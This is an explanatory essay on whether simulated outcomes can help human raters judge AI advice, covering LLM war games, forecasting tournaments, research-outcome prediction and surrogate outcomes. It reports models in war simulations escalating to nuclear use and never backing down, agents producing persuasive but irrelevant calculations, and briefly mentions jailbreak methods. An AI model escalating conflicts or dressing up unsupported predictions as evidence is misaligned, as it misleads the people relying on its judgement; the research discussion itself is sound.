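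In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games and reacted to each other's moves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model backed down or made a concession, although some reduced their level of violence. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Soviet leaders did when they removed their missiles from Cuba in 1962. If a simulated opponent never gives way, a rater would think every threat is pointless, even those that would have worked on a real leader.

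The games had no human players. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also notes that the scenarios were extreme and the models weren't the companies' best. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind real conflicts. Payne also thinks simulations need checking against known patterns of human reasoning before strategists can use them.

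Another problem with war games that rely on language models, according to Matlin (2026) in *Position*, is that the same model may write both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the model overestimates how well a naval blockade works, the simulated leader will order one and the blockade will succeed in the simulation. Matlin argues that nobody should use these games to inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

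### What forecasting tournaments show

Supporters of simulation can point out that AI systems have recently become very good at predicting real events. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had probably matched top human forecasters on its own benchmark. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

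Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with one of the AI companies, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Even so, anyone who doubted a year ago that language models could forecast world events this well was wrong.

Questions in these tournaments are mostly about what will happen, while a rater needs to know what each reply would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two steps between these kinds of question. One is the conditional forecast, which gives the chance of one event if another occurs. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on conditional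 questions.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong advice. Imagine that half of all cafés face a new competitor. Of these, 80% cut their prices, compared with 20% of the others. Profits fall at 70% of the cafés with a new competitor and at 20% of the rest, whether or not they cut prices. An accurate forecaster would say that profits fall at 60% of cafés that cut prices and at 30% of those that don't. A rater might conclude that price cuts reduce profits, when in this example they have no effect.

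The forecaster could fix this by making separate forecasts for cafés with and without a new competitor. But there may be dozens of such factors, and just ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. An AI system can work through that many, though it still has to identify which factors matter. At least one company tries something like this, but according to Astral Codex Ten, nobody has studied how well it works.

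The effect of a strategic or social decision is hard to study because nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times, then compare the true effect with the AI's forecast. This should show whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences, although players in a game may respond more predictably than real rivals do.

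Long-range advice is even harder to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system gave a 7% chance that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. If the true chance were 14%, the rate still probably wouldn't halve. An 80% chance of detecting the error would require about 130 independent questions of this kind, all running until 2040.

A good record of forecasting events weeks ahead is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead. Most things change little in a few weeks, so forecasters do well by starting from how often similar events have happened before. Over decades, people adapt and institutions change, and the Lucas critique applies more strongly. AI has changed quickly, and Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year.

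### Simulations that don't depend on one forecast

Most of these criticisms concern simulators used to predict a single outcome, but a simulation can also suggest reactions that the rater hadn't considered. If one simulated rival responds to the café's price cut by offering free refills, the rater can ask whether that is plausible and whether the advice prepares the owner for it, without knowing how often it would happen. Even Matlin accepts that language models can generate branches of a scenario, and thinks that open-ended war games are useful for finding faults in AI systems that influence decisions.

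A developer can also compare the same options under many different assumptions. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making*, a method for planning under deep uncertainty, to find options that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures and to identify the conditions in which those options fail. Here is a small version for the café, with a third reply that recommends a loyalty card. The figures are weekly profits.

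| Advice | Rival ignores it | Rival matches it | Rival starts a price war | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the price | £2,400 | £1,650 | £900 | £1,100 |
| Change nothing | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £400 |
| Offer a loyalty card | £2,250 | £1,950 | £1,800 | £200 |

Regret is the difference between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned if the rival reacted the same way. The price cut has the highest possible profit, but in a price war it earns £1,100 less than the best option. The loyalty card's regret is never more than £200, so a cautious rater might prefer it without estimating how likely each reaction is.

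The method doesn't need a single set of probabilities, but somebody still has to choose which reactions to include. If the developer left out the price war, the largest regret for the price cut would drop to £350, below the £400 for changing nothing. Asking a language model for a hundred reactions doesn't solve this if they are all variations on one idea. Matlin lists a failure of strategic imagination among the faults of war games run by language models, and simulated players who act alike whatever their personalities would add little variety. The developer could ask people who know the trade to add reactions.

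The case for simulation is strongest when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly and have data on the results. A delivery company that tests new fees every month can learn how its customers and competitors respond, and correct its simulator. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the models had not seen, the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers.

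Real data can also correct a simulator's estimates without retraining the simulator. Suppose 10,000 simulated customers spend £6 each on average under a new price list. The company tries the list on 200 real customers and finds that the simulator's predictions for them were 80p too high on average. It can then estimate average spending at £5.20. If the simulator predicts differences between customers well, this estimate will be more precise than one based on the 200 real customers alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several methods of this kind and recommends them over replacing people with simulations. None of these methods helps with a decision that nobody has made before, such as how to respond to a new kind of weapon.

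### Agreeing on the outcome but not on its value

Raters who all accept a simulated outcome may still disagree about whether it is good. Suppose a council asks a chatbot whether to close its high street to cars, and an accurate simulation shows fewer injuries and cleaner air, but also three shops going out of business and longer journeys for some disabled residents. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the reply that recommends closure. Better predictions won't change the other raters' minds if they disagree only because they care more about the shops.

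The simulation can at least help show why raters disagree. If they were split before reading it and agree afterwards, they had probably been predicting different outcomes. Raters who are still split, even though they say they believe the simulation, probably differ over values.

Ordinary training treats both kinds of split alike. If the chatbot initially gives each reply half the time, training with strength β = 5 will make it recommend closure 88% of the time, even though 40% of raters oppose it.

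With three options, there may be no majority ranking to learn. The players in Lamparth and colleagues' war game had three priorities: protecting American service members' lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. After seeing accurate simulations of plans A, B and C, raters who care most about lives might rank them A, B, C, those who care most about the ships B, C, A, and those who care most about escalation C, A, B. If the groups are equally large, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each plan one number can't represent this cycle. At best, it can score all three the same, even though every rater has a clear favourite.

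In the war game, the president ranked the three priorities for the players. A developer could similarly ask users to state their priorities and have raters apply them, but the advice also affects other people. The formula in RLHS counts only the user's utility. By that standard, the best advice for the café owner might be to phone her rival and agree that both will charge £4.50. In an accurate simulation, she would earn more, and the hindsight rating would be excellent.

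Price-fixing is illegal in Britain and many other countries, so a rater can reject a reply that suggests it without weighing anyone's interests. She can't rely on the law to rate advice to make a legal price rise that earns the owner an extra £300 a week and leaves the customers £400 worse off.

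## Research proposals and predicted experiments

Research is the best test of the limits of simulation, because the simulator has to predict something new and a developer can still check the prediction. When a rater compares two research proposals, nobody knows yet how either will turn out, but somebody can run the experiments. A researcher can often test two ideas on the same data, or run one chemical reaction with two additives, whereas the café owner can't repeat the same week at a different price to see which earns her more.

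### The same ideas before and after the work

Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot for a three-month project to make language models invent fewer facts. Two replies each propose a new method, and an expert rater has to pick the better one just by reading them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgements hold up after someone carries out the projects.

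The study tested 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had rated all of them in an earlier study. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. Each idea was randomly assigned to a researcher who had chosen its topic. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

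| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the research was carried out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones. Afterward, their scores fell by between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and barely changed on the other measures. The human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could be due to chance. The larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is much less likely to be. For most measures, an idea's early score was only weakly related to its later one, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the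 others.

To find out why the scores changed, Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Almost all the reviewers on the second panel, who saw the completed work, discussed the actual results, and they gave low scores to methods that barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed faults that the first panel had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

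The researchers who carried out the ideas also made about three changes to each, nearly all to details such as the choice of dataset. In six AI projects, they used automatic scoring instead of the proposed study with human judges, which removed part of the original appeal. Leaving out those six doesn't change the conclusions.

The later scores are still ratings, and each idea had only one attempt. Outcome bias may have made reviewers too harsh on sensible ideas that happened to fail, although luck should partly average out across 24 projects. The study also covers only prompting methods, which take unusually few resources to try.

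A simulator could supply some of what the first panel lacked without predicting any results, for example by pointing out a missing comparison or estimating the computing bill. But judging whether a method beats a simple alternative requires a prediction. Developers want such predictions because experiments can take a lot of skilled work, about 4,400 hours for the 43 projects.

### Picking the better of two ideas

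In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions against published results. They took pairs of methods from AI conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked models which method had performed better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched for and summarised earlier papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one method from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored close to 50%.

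Experts did no better than the untrained models. On 45 pairs about language models, a majority vote of five specialists was right 22 times, while the fine-tuned system was right 29 times. That gap could be chance, but the specialists did no better than guessing, even though most of them had published on the topic.

Published papers are a biased sample because researchers seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals. A system could therefore score well by recognising the paper's own method. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts. Accuracy didn't depend on which idea was newer, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't sway the system's predictions. They can't rule out other shortcuts.

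The better test used 33 pairs from the execution study, where the ideas were unpublished and the researchers had reported failures as well as successes. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. The trained model was right about 71% of the time when two methods had similar results and about 85% of the time when the results were further apart. The researchers chose training and test ideas from the same years, which makes this a weaker test of forecasting.

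Accuracy fell sharply outside language tasks. On newer pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best version scored 49%. Because of the scoring method, this could reflect no skill or a fair amount. Mule and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed at random once and then chose the same idea again would score 50%.

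They also trained versions that explain their choice, which a rater would find more useful than a verdict alone. But the version that did best on unfamiliar pairs often gave superficial reasons, such as one idea being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A rater would learn little from such reasons about why the idea might work, and could easily trust the verdict too much or too little.

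### How much of the best idea's gain a prediction captures

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict scores, which show how much better one idea is than another, rather than just pick the better idea. They started with working programs for eight old Kaggle contests, in which people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to these programs and ran them, and 269 gave usable data. Five models then read the existing program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

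To combine results across tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, and correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, had 0.13. Results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.39 for identifying dog breeds to 0.94 for spotting toxic comments, and Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

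Bansal and colleagues give a simple rule for what these figures are worth to someone choosing an idea: the top-ranked idea yields on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let r be the correlation between predicted and actual gains, so that r² = R². Assume that the two follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution.
2. An idea whose predicted gain is z standard deviations above average then has an actual gain that is, on average, r × z standard deviations above average.
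3. Among n ideas, the highest prediction is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is 1.54 for 10 ideas and 2.51 for 100.
4. The top-ranked idea therefore gains r × m on average, while the idea that is truly best gains m.
5. The ratio is r, or √R², however many ideas there are.

With an R² of 0.49, Opus 5.5 gets √0.49, or 70%, of the best idea's gain. The same rule applies, with an R² of 0.1, to the earlier case of picking the best-looking of 100 outputs with a noisy simulator. For a single task, the R² to use is that task's own, which gives Opus 5.5 between 62% and 97% of the best idea's gain, depending on the task.

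The assumption that gains are normally distributed matters most when a few ideas are far better than the rest. Suppose 99 ideas have gains with a standard deviation of 1, and the hundredth is a breakthrough worth 20. A simulator predicts the 99 perfectly but rates the breakthrough as average. Its R² is 0.2, so the rule predicts 45% of the best idea's gain, but choosing the idea it ranks highest yields only about 12%. In Bansal and colleagues' data, most changes also made little difference and a few made a large one.

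The 0.49 is also probably higher than a developer would see in practice. To get a wide range of results, the researchers asked for half the ideas to make the score worse while still sounding reasonable. A student choosing among ideas that are all meant to help would see smaller differences between them, which are harder to predict.

Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated how much ideas would change the score. When they fitted predicted changes against actual ones, the slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, where 1 would be ideal. But a rater sees the prediction and wants to know the result, so she needs the slope from fitting actual changes against predicted ones. That is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1, she should expect about 0.8, so for her the predictions are somewhat too large.

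Confident predictions sometimes had the wrong sign. When asked for a change that would make the dog-breed program worse, Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in part of the program. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Each change was tested only once, so some of these errors may be due to experimental noise.

### Records of past experiments

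In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulator predicts better when it can read about earlier experiments. They collected 2,653 records of changes to how developers build or run AI models. Producing these records took almost 172,000 hours on H100s, the specialised chips that many AI companies use. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the results of further changes, with and without the records in its prompt.

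Records from the same set-up raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.51 to 0.77. If predictions and results follow normal distributions, the predictions would put two changes in the right order 79% of the time instead of 68%. Records from other set-ups helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five ways of training small language models from scratch.

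Records also helped the model choose experiments. When it picked 3 changes out of 16, records from the same set-up reduced the gap between its picks and the best available change by 58%, and records from elsewhere reduced it by 52%. On one set-up, the weakest of 13 models with records (0.64) scored higher than the strongest without them (0.62), and telling Opus 5 to reason for longer made little difference.

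Records of past changes can also mislead. Changes involving Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, had helped in most of the other set-ups, so a simple statistical method based on similar past changes predicted that a variant of Muon would help a system called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse, because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted this result almost exactly without any records, presumably because it could read Nanochat's description.

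In all these studies, the simulator had a fixed metric to predict, so nobody had to decide what counted as success. The experiments were also quick: Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. And there were many similar past trials to learn from. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that speed and past trials are connected, because expensive experiments leave few records:

| What the experiments changed | Chip-hours per experiment | Records supplied | Rank correlation without records | With records |
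|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast a finished model runs | 16 | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Training a small language model | 18 | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics | 37 | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Training a small diffusion model, which generates text differently | 72 | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning for writing code | 407 | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The most expensive experiments had the fewest records and gained the least from them, but this pattern is not proof, because there were only five kinds of experiment and they differed in many ways. A project that takes a laboratory three years would leave even fewer records.

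### Chemistry, biology and physics

Laboratory experiments usually have a fixed measure, such as how much of a product a reaction yields, but a model can't run thousands of them overnight. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents 116 tasks from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. One task was to rank 13 versions of a reaction, each with a different additive, by yield. Agents had eight hours and could search the web and run their own calculations, though the rules forbade looking up the results.

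On the 100 tasks from published papers, the best agent's average rank correlation was 0.48, which corresponds to ordering two experiments correctly about 66% of the time. These tasks are probably harder than typical ones, because the researchers avoided comparisons in which the result simply rises with the dose and chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's performance. The other 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments that no model had helped to select, and 12 of the 13 agents did significantly better than random ranking on these.

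Astra did not do detectably better on its highest reasoning setting than on its medium one, although it took almost five times as long. Agents often ran elaborate calculations of quantities that they could compute but that didn't determine the measured result. A rater might find such a calculation persuasive because it looks like evidence.

The agents' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). So here too, a second simulator may be a weak check on the first.

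A rater would be safer if the simulator could indicate which of its predictions were unreliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models from around the end of 2025 answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Many questions required a number or a written answer, so these figures aren't comparable with accuracy at picking the better of two ideas.

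The experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time at every rating. In economics, Vivalt found that models' stated uncertainty was a fairly good guide to their errors, so the weakness may depend on the subject or on how researchers ask for the estimates.

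An expert rater could therefore decide which predictions to take seriously. But when she can tell that a result is predictable, she can often predict it herself, so the simulator helps her least when she has most reason to trust it.

### Raters who see the predictions

No published study seems to have tested whether people judge research proposals better after reading a predicted result. The systems above mostly give a number or a verdict. Wen and colleagues describe theirs as a black box that does little to help people and AI work together beyond ranking ideas. Mule and colleagues haven't measured how much their model would help in choosing real projects.

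*rTaste* (2026) provides a little evidence on how well AI agents judge their own ideas. Agents read a recent paper on language models and proposed five cheap experiments, and the researchers compared the agents' forecasts with the results of every proposal. The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but the researchers found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked as its best was better than the one it had written first. Some skill at forecasting may not be enough to improve the choice among ideas that all seemed promising to whoever proposed them.

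The Spanish foundation La Caixa already has language models score grant proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Two experts then quickly review the proposals with the lowest scores, and if both consider a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it without a full review. The model can't reject a proposal alone, which limits the damage from a mistaken score. However, researchers usually test such scores against reviewers' opinions, and Si and colleagues' results suggest that opinions formed before a study is done don't predict its results well.

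A developer could run a proper test with Wen and colleagues' pairs of methods, whose results are already in published papers. Specialists who haven't read those papers would predict which method in each pair scores higher, and half of them would see the system's prediction. If the specialists are right about half the time and the system about 64% of the time, they would do best to adopt its predictions and spend their time judging whether a higher score is worth having.

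### What a predicted score leaves out

In one Kaggle contest, a program must predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding an input that records whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, very close to the actual 2.75. But the giver's username is presumably known only when somebody gave a pizza, so the input would reveal the answer and be useless for predicting the outcome of new requests.

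Even a valid metric doesn't show whether a result is important. Wen and colleagues compare only methods with the same goal, such as two ways of making a model reason better. If one reply suggests that the student try to reduce invented facts and another that she study how people react to them, the predicted scores are on different scales, so the rater has to decide which question matters more.

Choosing by predicted score also can't make up for questions that nobody proposed. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. Part of this gap may reflect what journals and conferences accept, because the human ideas had passed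 peer review and the AI ideas were unfiltered. If the models' range is this narrow, even a perfect simulator could only identify the best idea within it.

Researchers also run experiments to learn something, and then a confident prediction of success is a reason not to bother. If a result has a probability p of being positive, the information it provides is on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

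Learning whether an experiment succeeded provides, on average, 1 bit of information if its chance of success was 50%, but only 0.29 bits if it was 95%. A rater who sees a simulated success for one proposal and an uncertain result for another will tend to prefer the first, even if a student would learn more from running the second.

If funders relied on such predictions, errors could go undiscovered, because nobody would run the experiments that a simulator wrongly predicted would fail. Separate funders wouldn't necessarily correct one another, because Tu and colleagues' agents tended to agree even when they were wrong. A funder could guard against this by funding a few randomly chosen rejected proposals. The results would show how often the simulator misses a good idea, and would add to the records that later predictions rely on.

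A research idea with a high predicted score can also be harmful. Wen and colleagues illustrate their test with two methods of jailbreaking (getting an AI model to ignore its safety rules), where the "better" method is the one that succeeds more often. Whether the work helps attackers or defenders more depends on who reads it and what they do next, which none of these systems predicts. Wang and colleagues warn that better prediction could speed up safety research but could equally speed up the development of more capable AI.

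For the most sensitive research, a rater may get no simulation. In Tu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. Developers have a good reason to build in these refusals, because an accurate prediction that a dangerous experiment would work also helps anyone who wants to carry it out.

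## Where simulation can be trusted, and whether that excludes the cases that matter most

A funder who doubts a predicted experimental result can pay to run the experiment, but nobody can check a plan to bury nuclear waste this way, because the result takes thousands of years to arrive. Suppose a government asks an AI system which of two sites to use, and a rater compares two replies that recommend different sites. The outcome simulator predicts that only one of the sites will leak over the next 10,000 years. The rater needs some reason to believe this prediction before she changes her rating.

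### Why a match with the past isn't proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can prove a computer model of a natural system true. They draw their examples from geology, including models of a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but expect the same to hold for many biological, economic and AI models.

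They distinguish closed systems from open ones. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Natural systems are open, so something the modeller left out can always matter. Their example is the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the speaker is out because her mother has died, the statement was incomplete rather than false. And finding her at home revising doesn't show that it's raining, because she might have stayed in on a sunny day.

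A model can match the data for the wrong reason. Its errors may cancel out, or two quite different models may produce the same output. Two simulators could reproduce fifty years of groundwater records from a waste site yet disagree completely about the year 5,000. Input errors too small to notice over fifty years may have large effects over thousands, and the site itself will change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened later. None of the models had predicted accurately.

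Modellers often tune a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fails this test, so the modellers adjust it again, and the test becomes part of the tuning. A developer who rewrites a simulator's prompt after every failed test is doing the same thing.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that matches with observation support a model, more so when the matches are many and varied. They object to treating this support as proof.

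Engineers usually validate a model for a stated use, under stated conditions and to a stated accuracy. A groundwater model might be good enough for deciding where to drill a well this year but not for predicting where waste will be in 10,000 years. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can check with high confidence whether a program solves its equations correctly, but that finding out whether the equations describe reality is the major bottleneck. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some modellers call validation essential and others impossible. They probably disagree partly about what "validation" means, since a model can be fit for a purpose without being true.

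Oreskes and colleagues also reply to the engineers that somebody has to decide how much accuracy is enough. One plan for Yucca Mountain required only that models be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations were adequate. Modellers may also relax a standard until their model can meet it.

A simulator that assists raters has a clearer purpose than most models, because it only has to make their ratings more accurate. Its *domain of validity* is the set of cases where a developer has shown that it does this, or has a good argument that it would.

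### A test that a developer could run

To find that domain for one simulator, a developer could proceed like this:

1. Collect pairs of outputs for which somebody already knows which one leads to better results, for example because a randomised trial compared the two pieces of advice. The results should be too recent for the simulator to have learned them in training.
2. Set these pairs aside and don't adjust the simulator on them.
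3. Randomly assign raters to one of three groups. One group reads only the outputs, another also reads the simulations, and another reads the outputs with a simple statistic about similar cases.
4. For each kind of output, compare how often each group prefers the better one.
5. From then on, show simulations only for the kinds of output where they helped, and repeat the test when the simulator or the AI system changes.

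One group gets the statistic because a detailed story may help no more than a single number, which is cheaper to produce and quicker to read. A trial shows only which advice works better on average, so the raters should judge advice for a group of people rather than for one person.

If raters are right 60% of the time without simulations and 70% of the time with them, the test needs about 360 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If simulations raise accuracy only to 65%, it needs about 1,470. These figures assume the ratings are independent, but raters who judge the same pair will tend to make the same mistake, so the developer needs many different pairs as well as many raters.

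Testing many kinds of output also risks false positives. If simulations made no difference to any of 20 kinds, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still show an apparent effect in one of them on average. The developer should therefore confirm each success on new cases before relying on it.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this full test. Liang and colleagues came close when they had shoppers rate a chatbot before and after learning how a purchase had turned out, but the shoppers saw true outcomes, not simulated ones. Most studies of simulated patients and customers check whether the simulation matches real people, not whether it helps a rater.

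### Early results in place of late ones

The test also needs outcomes that have already happened. If the important ones take years, a developer might use an earlier outcome as a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out when this is legitimate.

Suppose two chatbots advise unemployed people, and the developer cares about who has a job nine years later. Let W be the chatbot that a person used, S the early results (such as employment over the first 18 months), X what the developer knew about the person beforehand, and Y the outcome after nine years. The central condition, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, is

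Y is independent of W, given S and X.

In other words, if two people have the same background and the same early results, knowing which chatbot each used doesn't help predict what happens to them later. The advice may affect the later outcome only through the early results.

The developer then takes older records of people whose late outcomes are known and calculates the *surrogate index*,

μ(s, x) = the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x.

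The difference in the average index between the two groups equals the long-term effect if two more conditions hold. The groups have to be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures. And early results have to predict late ones in the same way in the old records as in the new experiment. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The average of Y in a group is the average, over its members, of the Y that we would expect given their S, their X and their chatbot.
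2. By Prentice's condition, the chatbot drops out, so this is the Y that we would expect given S and X alone.
3. Because the old records are comparable, this expected Y is μ(S, X).

Suppose one chatbot raises employment after 18 months by 6 percentage points. In the old records, people with a job after 18 months are 50 points more likely than similar people without one to have a job after nine years. The predicted long-term effect is then half of 6, or 3 points.

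Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme with nine years of data. They hid the long-term results in Riverside and tried to recover them with records from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, where they hid who had received the training. Six quarters of early results gave estimates close to the real nine-year effects on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of estimates based on the long-term outcomes themselves. The index can give more precise estimates than the real outcome because it leaves out later chance events unrelated to the programme.

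This could make a simulator much easier to validate. It would only have to predict the first 18 months, which a developer can check within two years, and the index would cover the rest.

But the data that make the method attractive can't show whether Prentice's condition holds, because they don't record both the treatment and the late outcome for any one person. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise earnings through skills that test scores don't measure. They hope researchers will build a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies. Six quarters of employment data might then be a reasonable basis for judging a new training programme, though not advice to emigrate.

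### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Relying on the wrong surrogate can kill people. Heart attack survivors who often have extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three such drugs. By March 1989, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had first tried the drugs. For the main comparison, researchers randomly gave the 1,727 patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed either that drug or a placebo.

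After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

A simulator that predicted suppression perfectly would have shown a success for every patient who entered the main comparison, and a rater who trusted the surrogate would have approved of the drug each time. Prentice's condition failed because the drugs affected survival in some way other than through the extra beats, and the researchers still didn't know how after the final results.

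The trial's findings also have a limited scope. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended them to kinds of heart disease the trial hadn't studied. Similarly, a developer who finds that a simulator fails for one kind of advice shouldn't assume it fails for every other kind.

### How often early results mislead

Technology companies have more experience with surrogates than almost anyone, because they run thousands of short experiments a year and care about what users do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that an effect often changes in size over the long run but rarely changes direction. For example, when Pinterest added badges to its app, the gain in daily users shrank from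 7% to 2.5% but never became a loss.

Some of the best data come from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from 14 days of data with conclusions from 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but the 14-day data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days. Both figures can be true if most changes do little. For example, if 100 of 1,000 changes are worth launching, and a team using the early data misses 30 of these and wrongly approves 20 others, its decisions still match the later results for 950 changes, or 95%.

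Short-term effects sometimes reverse over time, and this seems to happen mostly when platforms change the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they watched more than a comparison group.

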